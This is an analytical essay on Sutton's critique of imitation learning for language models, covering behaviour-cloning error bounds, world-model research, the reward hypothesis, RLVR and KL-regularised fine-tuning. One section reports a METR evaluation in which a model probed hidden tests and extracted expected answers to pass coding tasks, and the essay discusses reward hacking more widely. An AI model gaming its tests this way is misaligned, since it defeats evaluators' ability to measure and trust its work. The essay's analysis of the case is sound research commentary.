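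Suppose that a task has H steps, each worth up to 1 point, and that the imitator makes a mistake with probability ε at each step. In the worst case a mistake at step t throws it off for good and costs it the remaining H − t points. The expected loss is then up to about

ε(H − 1) + ε(H − 2) + … ≈ εH² / 2

With an error rate of one in a thousand, this comes to 5 points out of 100 on a 100-step task, but 500 out of 1,000 on a 1,000-step task. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that losses can actually grow with the square of the task's length, even in an environment with only three states. A standard remedy is to let the learner act and ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches. Losses then grow only in proportion to the length, provided that the learner can recover from mistakes. This remedy isn't available for a model trained on a trillion tokens of web text, because nobody can ask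 the writers how they would have continued the model's output.

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found that the older analysis is too pessimistic for models trained on the log loss. That analysis counted the share of steps on which the imitator chose a different action from the expert. Log probabilities add up along a sequence, so the log loss on a demonstration is minus the log of the probability the model assigns to the entire demonstration. A low loss therefore constrains whole sequences of actions as well as single steps.

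Foster and colleagues assume a deterministic expert and an imitator that applies one policy at every step, as a language model does. If the total reward stays within a fixed range, the number of demonstrations the imitator needs doesn't grow with the length of the task. If each step has its own reward, the imitator's shortfall relative to the expert grows in proportion to the task's length rather than its square. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitators did no worse relative to the expert on longer tasks. Results for text generation were mostly similar, though less clear.

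These guarantees need conditions that human text may not meet. One is that some setting of the imitator's weights reproduces the expert exactly. Another is that the expert is deterministic. The refund agents were not deterministic given the model's inputs. With such experts, the quadratic growth can return when every step carries a reward and mistakes are hard to undo.

In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi and Block (2025) dropped the assumption that the imitator can match the expert, and compared the imitator with the best model it could have become. With next-token prediction, the gap between them can widen as sequences get longer. A more robust version limits the gap to growing roughly in proportion to sequence length, and no next-token-style objective can do better. An imitator that can't match the expert is probably the more realistic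 case for a base model, since no network is likely to reproduce exactly how everyone on the web writes.

Foster and colleagues' setup also bears on Sutton's argument. Their imitator never sees a reward, but their guarantee covers how well it performs relative to the expert on whatever reward the task has. A learner with no goal during training can therefore match much of an expert's success at the expert's goal. It also reproduces the expert's failures, because the theory doesn't require the expert to be good.

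### Does predicting text teach a model what will happen?

Whether knowing what people wrote leads to knowing what will happen is mostly a question for experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tested whether an agent could learn to experiment by copying records of experiments, and their results are among the more encouraging.

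The environment had five variables, A to E, and in each episode a new hidden pattern of causes connected them. The expert first changed each variable in turn to see what it affected. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used what it had found to choose the best action. The agent learned only by imitating records of the expert doing this. D had no effect on E in every training episode, even indirectly, but was the most important cause of E in the test.

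The agent ran its experiments, discovered the new connection, and used it to earn close to the highest possible reward. Its choices were closer to the ideal strategy than to strategies based on correlations alone or simple rules such as repeating whatever had given E its highest value so far. It failed if it could only watch the variables during the test, without intervening. In a harder version with ten variables, the agent received a cue about which five were relevant, and it experimented correctly on combinations it had never seen in training. Lampinen and colleagues also found that Chinchilla, a language model trained only on next-token prediction, could learn such strategies from a few worked examples in its prompt if the examples included explanations and reasoning.

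This result is compatible with the boxes and the frog. The expert there knew where the prize was and left it out of the record, whereas here the expert began knowing no more than the agent, and the record showed how it found out. So a learner may be able to learn how to investigate from a corpus that doesn't contain the answer. This only partly answers Sutton, because the agent still had to act and observe the results before it knew anything about the new case.

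#### Planets without Newton

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more discouraging result. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around suns. Its predictions of later positions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in those positions (R² above 0.9999).

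Vafa and colleagues then trained the model a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, using the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions were poor, although the task should have been easy for a model that had learned Newton's mechanics, because the force follows from the masses and the distance. When the researchers searched for a formula to describe the predictions, they got a different nonsensical one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one body's mass. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a comparison model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

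Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Models trained on game records usually proposed legal moves. But when the researchers trained one to draw the board that a game had led to, it often got pieces wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves correct. It had learned enough about the board for its original training task. In their main test, a transformer pretrained on Othello was no better than an untrained one at treating two games alike when they led to the same board, and it was worse at telling different boards apart.

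*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the planetary failure to the design of Vafa and colleagues' model, which cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. The model began with no information about which bins were neighbours, and even after training it had only a rough map of space. Liu and colleagues gave their model continuous coordinates and added noise to its inputs during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

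The model then predicted orbits well, but it still didn't represent forces precisely. With access to 100 earlier positions, it encoded almost perfectly the dimensions of the planet's ellipse, the shape Johannes Kepler used to describe orbits before Newton. When Liu and colleagues limited it to the last two positions, it encoded the force almost perfectly instead, with an R² of about 0.999. The version that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions, so accuracy alone wouldn't have led anyone to choose the one that encoded Newton's forces.

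Neither experiment used human text, though the results are sometimes cited in arguments against language models. The models predicted where a planet would be and were then given its actual position, which is what Sutton offers as an example of ground truth. If a model can learn to predict real outcomes without learning the underlying law, a transition model built from experience could have the same weakness. Sutton's agent could also act, which might help, as it did for Lampinen's agents. Neither planetary study tested this, because the models could not act.

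#### Predicting the results of actions

The more direct test of a transition model is to describe a situation and an action and ask what the agent will observe next. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) contains a typical prompt, which tells the language model that it is a world model for ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of simple science tasks, and asks it to reason about an action's effect before predicting the next observation.

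*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) extends this kind of prediction to seven domains, including web browsing, Android phones and software engineering. In one example, an agent runs a Python script, and the model has to work out from the array sizes that the computer will run out of memory, and produce the error message. Predicting that message requires following what the program does, even though people have posted many similar ones online.

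*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) contains the test closest to Sutton's challenge. Its method rewards a language model for predicting a next state close to the real one, and the evaluation measures accuracy on 512 unseen cases per benchmark, before and after this extra training. In one benchmark, which consists of customer-service tasks, the next state includes the user's reply. One sample output from the trained model describes several plausible replies before predicting one of them. Developers can evidently train a model to make the prediction that Sutton said was missing, and score it, although the reward comes from interaction and not from the original text.

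*WMLLM* (2026) reports that, on benchmarks, pretrained language models predict well over short horizons but less reliably over long ones, unless they get additional structure or training. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes next-token prediction as a possible source of implicit knowledge about how environments behave, which training on records of interaction can improve. Both papers are hard to reconcile with Sutton's unqualified statement that these models can't predict what will happen. They also give little support to Patel's claim in the interview that language models are the best world models anyone has made.

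Even when a model learns from experience, better prediction doesn't automatically produce better choices. An agent may predict every item on a web page correctly and still not know which button to press. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) describes a method in which the agent states what it understands about a situation and what it is unsure of, then trains on targets built from those statements. This method outperformed training to predict the next observation across several model sizes and kinds of environment, although all the models came from the Qwen family.

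### Can a language model be surprised?

Sutton's claim that a language model can't be surprised is false of pretraining. Information theorists call the pretraining loss on a token, −ln p, its surprisal. The network computes a score for each token and turns the scores into probabilities. Training raises the recorded token's score with a gradient of 1 − π(a*), where π(a*) is the probability the model gave that token. The gradient is 0.5 if the model gave the token a 50% chance and 0.99 if it gave it a 1% chance. Patel made the same point when he described next-token prediction as predicting what's next and then updating on the surprise.

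Sutton was evidently thinking of a model in use, whose weights no longer change, but such a model can still adjust its later predictions in response to events. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which a language model with fixed weights predicts how proposed experiments will turn out. The system runs a few of the proposals that the model rated highest and adds the real results to the model's context, which improves its predictions. The adjustment lasts only as long as the results stay there.

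Patel's own example, a model that restarts a mathematics problem, was weaker because the model has only read its own tokens at that point, and nothing has happened outside it. By the reasoning of Ortega and colleagues, those tokens give it no new information about the world. The example still has some merit, since rereading one's work in mathematics can expose a real contradiction. A failed unit test or an unexpected reply from a customer would have answered Sutton's objection more directly.

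*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) lists three recent methods, ECHO, PaW and DGS-WM, that add the environment's real responses as prediction targets during reinforcement learning. The next token the model learns to predict is therefore sometimes part of a real response, and an unexpected response also changes the weights that choose the action.

### Turning the next token into a reward

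Two methods from 2025 take Patel's comparison literally and apply reinforcement learning to ordinary next-token prediction. In both, the model writes out some reasoning before it predicts, so it can explore by trying different reasoning.

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) use the 0/1 reward. The model reads part of a document, reasons, and predicts how the text continues. It earns 1 if its prediction exactly matches the next token or tokens, and 0 otherwise. They trained the model on competition mathematics problems and their solutions, using only positions where a smaller model was uncertain about the next token.

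At the easiest of these positions, the trained model predicted the next token correctly 45.1% of the time, against 41.6% for the starting model when it chose its most probable token. At the hardest, the figures were 23.8% and 20.4%. When the starting model had to reason first, it was correct only 3.3% of the time at the easiest positions, so a good part of the training must have gone into learning to use reasoning for this unusual task.

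Dong and colleagues then applied RLVR to both models. The model with reinforcement pre-training reached 58.3% on a set of 200 test questions, and the original reached 52.7%. A third model, which had continued with ordinary next-token training on the same text, fell to 10.7% and recovered only to 13.0% after RLVR. The third model's low scores may be weaker evidence against imitation than they appear. The starting model had already learned to reason at length from another model's output, and training it on short published solutions may have broken that habit. The test was also small.

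The reward has the same flaw as in the refund example, because the best policy is always to name the most common continuation. Next-token accuracy doesn't measure whether the model's probabilities have become worse in the process.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use the log score instead. The model writes a thought c before predicting the next token, and the reward is how much the thought helped:

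r = log p(a* | text, c) − log p̄(a* | text)

Here p̄ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without first generating a thought. If a thought raises the probability of "54" from 0.2 to 0.6, its reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, its reward is about −0.69. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that, averaged over the text, this reward equals the thought's reduction in cross-entropy. In the refund case, a thought that leads to a 60/40 forecast therefore gets a higher average reward than one that leads to near-certainty.

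They tested the method on two base models, and then gave every version the same supervised fine-tuning and RLVR. The scores are averages over mathematics and science benchmarks, in per cent:

| Model and last stage of pretraining | Before fine-tuning and RLVR | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, unchanged | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, more next-token prediction | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |
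| Nemotron-Nano-12B, next-token prediction only | 42.8 | 65.3 |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B, RLP | 61.3 | 68.1 |

The larger model's gain from RLP shrinks from 18.5 points to 2.8 after later training. On science questions, the ordinary model scored higher, 66.9% to 64.8%, when Hatamizadeh and colleagues averaged over several sampled answers instead of taking the most probable one. With RLP, the model seems to learn earlier some of what post-training would have taught it anyway, plus a little more.

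Generating thoughts takes a lot of computation, so a comparison on equal text favours RLP. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also gave ordinary pretraining 35 times as much text, so that both methods used the same computation. RLP still scored higher on the smaller model, with 43.4% against 38.0%. Against reinforcement pre-training at equal computation, it scored 42.9% to 35.7%. It also worked on ordinary web pages, without a filter to pick out difficult tokens or a starting model that had already learned to reason.

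In both methods the model tries things and learns from a reward, unlike in ordinary pretraining. But the reward still comes from what a person wrote, and the model's prediction has no effect on the rest of the document. If the worksheet misprints the answer to the apple problem as 45, reasoning that correctly arrives at 54 gets no reward in reinforcement pre-training, and RLP penalises that reasoning if it lowers the model's probability for 45. The benchmarks, however, score models against correct answers, not against the next token of a web page. Since the scores went up, reasoning that helps a model predict what people wrote must often help it get the answer right too, at least in mathematics and science.

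## Does a reward supply the right answer that imitation lacks?

Sutton told Patel that without a goal there is no right thing to say. He is correct that no reply can be best without a purpose. But a reply can be true even if it serves no purpose, and Sutton's claim that text gives a model no prior knowledge also requires that there be nothing true for the model to know.

### The reward hypothesis

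McCarthy defined intelligence by the ability to achieve goals "in the world". Sutton's reward hypothesis, which he named in 2004, holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) points out that if both claims are true, anyone who solves reinforcement learning has solved AI. In 2021 Sutton, Silver and two co-authors put forward the "reward is enough" hypothesis, which adds that all the abilities we associate with intelligence serve the pursuit of reward. In a discussion that year, transcribed by AIhub, someone asked Sutton whether an agent that tries to maximise reward in a general enough setting will become generally intelligent, and he replied, "Yeah, it's not unfair."

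Bowling and colleagues worked out when the reward hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. Because outcomes are uncertain, the ranking also covers gambles between histories. A reward can express the ranking exactly when it meets five conditions:

1. Completeness: for any two gambles, it puts one above the other or counts them as equally good.
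2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: mixing the same third gamble into A and B, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them ranks higher.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same event t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor γ(t), between 0 and 1.

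The value u of a history that begins with event t and continues with h is then

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for t. A history of three events is worth r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃.

Bowling and colleagues derive the reward from a ranking that somebody already has. The reward represents the goal in numbers, but the theorem doesn't determine what the goal should be.

Some goals that Sutton would reject also meet the conditions. Suppose a developer sees each of a model's forecasts next to the token that followed, and ranks histories by their total log score. This ranking meets all five conditions, so accurate next-token prediction counts as a goal under Sutton's hypothesis. His objection that predicting tokens doesn't influence them depends on the words "in the world" in McCarthy's definition.

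Some ordinary aims, however, fail the conditions. Suppose a company allows its refund desk at most 10 false promises per 100 calls. Script A resolves 60 calls in 100 and makes no false promises, while script B resolves 80 and makes 15. The company prefers A, because B breaks the rule. Now suppose that half of all calls go to a third script that never makes a false promise. If B handles the other half, the overall rate is 7.5 per 100, which the rule allows, so the company prefers B because it resolves more calls. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with such constraints can violate continuity too.

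*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current situation and action. For example, an editor might accept British or American spelling in a text but not a mixture, which has the same structure as one of the paper's counterexamples. If each word earns its own reward, the two consistent versions of "colour" and "honour" have the same combined reward as the two mixed versions, so the consistent versions can't both score higher than the mixed ones. The editor's requirement violates the fifth condition.

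The spelling problem matters less for language models than it might seem. Bowling and colleagues note that the first four conditions are enough if the reward can depend on the whole history, and the rewards used in RLHF and RLVR usually score a complete answer. The refund company's rule is harder to express as a reward because it limits an average over many calls. Whether we say that the company has no proper goal or that the reward hypothesis is false of it, the hypothesis covers less than its wording suggests.

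### A true answer and a good reply

The best reply to the question about the farmer's apples depends on the goal, even though the farmer always has 54 left. For a parent who wants the worksheet finished before bed, the best reply is "54". A parent who wants the child to manage the next problem alone might do better to ask "How many apples are in the seven crates?" Even a false reply can be the best one. A teacher who wants pupils to check each other's work might write 57 on the board and wait for somebody to object.

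What a speaker wants affects which reply is best, but not whether a reply is true. Sutton's premise that imitation has no ground truth therefore holds for the best reply. If he means only that a base model doesn't know what it ought to say, the lack of a goal is enough to show that. But he concludes that text gives a model no prior knowledge at all, which would also require showing that a model can't learn truths from text.

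Sutton's account of knowledge doesn't make truth depend on reward. In his note of November 2001, he gives the example "I can get to the lunchroom by going down one floor". Anyone can check this by going down a floor and looking for the lunchroom, whether or not they are hungry. He also told Patel that an agent's transition model is "not learned from reward". He therefore accepts that ground truth doesn't require a goal. To argue that language models have no ground truth, he has to rely on his claim that they predict only what people would say, which is too strong for text that records events.

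Knowing what is true also helps with goals chosen later. Both parents need to know that the answer is 54, one to write it down and the other to check the child's answer. A model that already gives high probability to true answers has a head start on either parent's goal.

This depends on the text being mostly right. One commenter on the interview imagined replacing everything a model reads about the origin of life with plausible but subtly wrong theories. The model would repeat them, as would a student whose textbooks contained only those theories, and neither could find the mistakes without outside evidence. The thought experiment supports Sutton on the need for checking, but it doesn't show that a model trained on accurate textbooks has learned nothing.

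### Who decides what earns reward?

When Patel asked what the reward should be for a general agent, Sutton answered, "The reward function is arbitrary." He suggested that part of the reward could be for increasing the agent's understanding of its environment. An animal's rewards come from its biology, but somebody has to choose a machine's. In chess, a programmer might set the reward at 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. *3.2 Goals and Rewards*, a set of reader's notes, warns against adding a reward for capturing pieces, because the program may then capture them even when doing so loses the game.

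Bowling and colleagues treat this case separately. The designer has the preferences, may observe things that the agent can't, and passes rewards to the agent. Their theorem still applies, but the designer now decides what counts as right, much as whoever wrote the page determines the correct next token in pretraining. Sutton therefore can't fault imitation for taking its standard from other people, because most practical reinforcement learning does too.

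Rewards differ from imitation in a way that supports Sutton's argument. A reward can score replies that no person has written, while the training text supplies only one continuation. The choice of goal is still arbitrary in Sutton's sense, but people don't choose the result of pursuing it. In chess, for example, people decided that checkmate wins the game, but whether a particular sacrifice leads to checkmate doesn't depend on what anyone decides.

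### Do language models have goals?

Many online commenters on the interview disputed Sutton's claim that language models have no goals. Some said that an intelligent system can pursue somebody else's goals, as a good servant does. Others pointed out that developers already train reasoning models to get answers right, and that Sutton could say these models have no goal only by using the word in an unusual way. They suspected him of deciding in advance what language models can't do and then discounting any behaviour to the contrary. One commenter proposed dropping reward, since a system that only reduces its prediction errors would still learn abstractions and a model of the world.

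Sutton's earlier writing helps these critics. According to notes headed *Rich Sutton*, he argued in a 2016 essay that whether a system has a goal depends partly on the observer, and that we should think of it as having one when that helps us understand its behaviour. *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, a summary of Sutton's 2020 paper on the subject, gives the example of a thermostat, which its user sees as trying to maintain a temperature.

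A language model that writes code, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again easily meets this standard. A good way to predict its next step is to assume that it is trying to make the tests pass. A base model is a less clear case, because its output is usually easier to predict from the kind of document it is continuing than from any goal.

Sutton could reasonably grant that language models have goals in the thermostat's sense and answer that this isn't enough, since a thermostat doesn't learn. While acting, a learner also needs some sign of whether it is doing well. He complained to Patel that a language model learns from "something that will never be available during its normal life". For example, a customer who asks about a refund doesn't supply the ideal reply for the model to copy, but may well come back if the money doesn't arrive.

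On this account, imitation and reinforcement learning differ in the information each one uses, so nobody has to settle what a goal is. The account also counts against much of the reinforcement learning that developers now do. A person who asks a model a real question usually doesn't have the answer key, so the reward used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is often missing in ordinary use too.

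### What rewards check

Developers use several kinds of reward that differ in how closely they depend on events. For the refund question, a reward model would estimate which reply people prefer. A written rubric would list criteria, such as "gives the bank's usual processing time" and "doesn't promise a date", for a person or another model to apply. An automatic check could compare the reply with the date in the company's records. For a reward based on consequences, developers would have to wait until Friday to check whether the money had come.

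| Source of reward | What it checks a reply against | How a bad reply can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference (RLHF) | A prediction of what raters would choose | It sounds convincing, or the raters are mistaken |
| Written rubric | Criteria that somebody wrote in advance | It meets the criteria and fails in some other way |
| Automatic check (RLVR) | A known answer, a test or formal rules | The test has gaps, or the model finds the answer key |
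| Measured consequences | Something that happened afterwards | The measurement leaves out part of what people want |

Even automatic checks, which look the most objective, often depend on work that people did earlier. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* explains that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark because somebody has already done the research. Some tasks can't be checked this easily. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but testing whether it is good for people in general would take years.

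Consequences can be slow, and a person still has to decide which ones matter. A patient's resting heart rate can be measured, for example, but someone has to decide that the aim is to lower it. Silver and Sutton accept this. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a passage in which they suggest that a neural network could compute the reward from the agent's interactions with both the user and the environment. The user would guide how the network adapts the reward, and measurements would supply the evidence.

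Sutton told Patel that the right thing to do is whatever brings reward. If so, all four sources supply it, and a reward model that scored a fluent "57" above a curt "54" would make 57 the right answer. Yet Silver and Sutton object to using experts' ratings as a reward because an expert may undervalue a good strategy, which implies that the strategy is good by some standard other than the rating. Sutton could reply that the reward defines what is right for the learner, while the designer judges the reward by the designer's own aim. That reply is consistent, but it means that a reward supplies the right answer only as far as it matches that aim.

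Sutton's stricter standard is that events during the learner's normal life must show whether it was right. Most human ratings and rubrics don't meet this standard. Measured consequences do, provided they arrive soon enough to learn from. Automatic checks vary in how well they meet it. A proof checker can check a proof whenever a model attempts one, using the rules of logic instead of an answer key. When a model runs a program, the output is a real result, but a person may have written the test that decides whether it is correct.

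### When a passing score isn't a success

A recent evaluation shows how far a score can depart from what its designers wanted. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

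METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some intermediate submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol included code designed to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts:

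| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The model's behaviour was the same in all three rows, but the last estimate is about 24 times the first. METR doesn't consider any of the estimates a robust measurement of the model's abilities. It also says that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

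Reward hacking during training works the same way. If the test result had been the reward, extracting the expected answer would have been right by Sutton's definition. Under METR's usual rule, this counts as a failure, because the evaluators wanted to know whether the model could do the work. They based their standard on the task's purpose, which the tests only partly captured.

This is a good reason to reject the idea that reward defines what is right, but it isn't evidence that imitation would do better. A base model doesn't try to pass the tests or do the work unless the text it is continuing leads it to. METR evaluated a finished model, so its results don't show whether the model learned to cheat from rewards during training or from text.

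Sutton could even use the case in his favour. The tests were a substitute for what software is supposed to do, and a program that only games them would soon disappoint anybody who relied on it. Rewards from long-term use would catch many such failures, but not all, because a learner can also exploit a measured consequence. A health assistant rewarded for a lower resting heart rate could recommend beta blockers, which slow the heart, to people who don't need them. Their heart rates would fall, so the reward would come from an event in the world, as Sutton asks, but the advice would still be bad.

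## In what sense can imitation be a prior for reinforcement learning?

Whether a reward is well or badly chosen, it can only affect answers that the learner produces, so a learner that never produces a good answer learns nothing from the reward for one. Defenders of training on human text before reinforcement learning base their case on this, because they think imitation makes good answers common enough to find.

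### The cold start

Suppose that an untrained learner picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. The chance that it writes one particular ten-token answer is

(1 / 50,000)¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁴⁷

Even if a million different wordings were correct, the chance would be about 10⁻⁴¹. A computer trying a billion answers a second would need around 10³² seconds on average to find a correct one, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

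Random guessing fails mostly because answers are long. If the checker accepted a bare "54" for the apple problem, and "54" were a single token, about one in 3,100 groups of 16 random guesses would contain it, so a developer could wait for a correct guess. But a working program or a written-out proof can run to thousands of tokens, and random guessing would almost never produce one.

Now take a base model that solves some harder problem on 1% of its attempts. The chance that 16 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁶, or about 0.85. Developers often train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which gives answer j in a group an advantage of

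Aⱼ = (rⱼ − r̄) / s

where rⱼ is its reward, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Leaving out some safeguards against overly large steps, the change to the weights is proportional to the sum of Aⱼ ∇log π(yⱼ) over the group. As before, prompts on which all 16 attempts fail contribute nothing, because every advantage is zero. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls them "zero-variance prompts". If one attempt succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9 and each failure's is about −0.26. With four successes, each one's advantage is only 1.7, so GRPO gives a success more weight when it is rare.

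The exact gradient of the expected reward isn't zero in the 1% case. But a developer can only estimate it from samples, and the estimate stays at zero until a sample succeeds. About 15 groups out of 100 contain a success for the base model, and in practice none do for the random learner.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning after pretraining, describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the model could not do the task. More sophisticated methods don't necessarily help. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four methods on a graph puzzle that the base model never solved, including two that estimate how promising each intermediate step is. None of the four earned a reward, even though those two trained for about five times as long as the others. All four learned a smaller version of the puzzle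 that the base model sometimes solved.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that, across training checkpoints, the share of problems on which every attempt failed had a correlation of −0.86 with the model's relative performance. This is weaker evidence, because a poor model will also fail every attempt on more problems for other reasons.

A learner can get past a cold start without copying people. *GanitLLM* (2026), which studies mathematical reasoning in Bengali, compares ordinary GRPO with a version that starts on easier problems. On the harder of two benchmarks, ordinary GRPO stalled while the easier-first version kept improving. On the easier benchmark, ordinary GRPO eventually caught up. However, both versions had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so neither started from nothing. *S-GRPO* (2026) uses the more conventional method of adding supervised examples when a model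 that works with images never finds a correct answer.

The cold start is hardly a problem in some tasks. When a program plays Go against itself, one side wins and earns a reward even if both play at random. So the arithmetic supports a narrower claim than Patel's supporters sometimes make. A learner that writes long answers and gets a single reward at the end needs a starting policy that sometimes succeeds, but that policy need not come from human text.

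### How much does one reward teach?

Patel puts the same difficulty in terms of information. He estimates that a language model learns "O(1) bits per episode" from rewards for final outcomes, meaning roughly one bit however long the episode is, and an episode may be tens of thousands of tokens long. A bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, learning whether it succeeded gives on average

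H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, so one bit is the maximum for a pass-or-fail reward:

| Success rate at the start | Groups of 16 with no success | Average information per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0015% | 1 bit |
| 1% | 85% | 0.08 bits |
| One in a million | 99.998% | 0.00002 bits |

A base model that raises the success rate from one in a million to one in two makes each attempt nearly 50,000 times as informative. In this sense, the information argument and the cold-start argument are the same.

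Pretraining gives feedback on every token. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half carries one bit, so 10,000 such tokens carry 10,000 bits. A reinforcement learning attempt of the same length, graded pass or fail, carries at most one bit on average. Patel's follow-up, *bits per sample*, writes bits per unit of computation as samples per unit of computation times bits per sample. Reinforcement learning does badly on both factors. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains that it gets fewer samples per unit of computation because the model has to generate each attempt token by token, which takes far more computing time than reading an existing text.

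Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* offers a rough check on how much a model learns from each token in pretraining. If GPT-4 has about a trillion parameters and its developers trained it on about ten trillion tokens, its weights could store about three bits per token. That is a plausible amount for a model to learn from each token, but the calculation shows only how much the weights could hold.

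The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) collects two objections to the one-bit figure. Rishabh Agarwal argues that a success the learner expected once in a million attempts should change the weights more than one it expected once in ten. Under the formula, the rare success does carry about 20 bits, but the average information per attempt is tiny because such successes almost never happen. Susan Zhang points out that the limit applies to a single pass-or-fail mark for a whole answer. Rewards for intermediate steps can supply information in proportion to the length of the episode.

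Some bits are also more useful than others. Many of the bits in a web page record which of several equivalent phrases the writer chose, whereas one bit indicating that it helps to check a calculation could improve thousands of later answers. So Patel's estimate explains why learning long answers from scratch is so slow, but it doesn't measure how much a few rewards can improve a model that already succeeds fairly often.

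Sutton could use the estimate to support his own view, since his agent would learn mostly from what it observes, not from the reward. A learner that reads a long error message and keeps only the word "failed" discards most of what it could have learned. Patel agrees that animals learn much more from experience than a final reward alone could teach them.

### A prior over behaviour

So far "prior" has meant little more than a helpful starting point. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives it an exact meaning for training that penalizes the model for moving away from the base policy, as RLHF usually does.

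Write π₀(y) for the probability that the base policy gives to a whole answer y, and π(y) for the probability under the policy in training. Training maximises

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base policy, multiplied by a number β that sets how much reward it takes to justify moving away. If Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, one can define a target policy

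π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and rewrite the objective as

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its best value, zero, when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof. The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior.

Suppose that exactly one answer is correct, that it earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, and that β is 0.2. Then exp(1/0.2) is about 148, so the update multiplies the odds of the correct answer by 148. From a prior of 0.01, its probability becomes

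(0.01 × 148) / (0.01 × 148 + 0.99) ≈ 0.60

From a prior of 10⁻⁶ it becomes only about 0.00015. From a prior of 0 it stays at 0, whatever the reward.

In the middle case, lowering β to 0.05 makes the update multiply the odds by about 485 million, which raises a prior of 10⁻⁶ to a probability of about 0.998. But calculating this optimum requires knowing the reward for every answer. A learner that samples from the base policy still has to find the correct answer, which takes about a million attempts on average. The formula therefore describes the policy that training should end with, but not whether training can get past the cold start to reach it.

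The prior also affects the result when several answers are correct. If the base model writes "There are 54 apples left" four times as often as an equally rewarded alternative, the optimal policy with the penalty does too. Without the penalty, any policy that gives only the highest-scoring answers is optimal, even one that always gives the same one. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and cite cases of it in translation, summarisation and dialogue. They conclude that fine-tuning is better understood as inference than as reinforcement learning. Their argument is more convincing for a chatbot, which needs varied replies, than for a proof, where one valid answer may be enough.

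In practice, the base policy matters even without an explicit penalty for moving away from it, because reinforcement learning starts its search there. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that such penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. How well they work as a safeguard is a separate question.

#### Does this answer Sutton?

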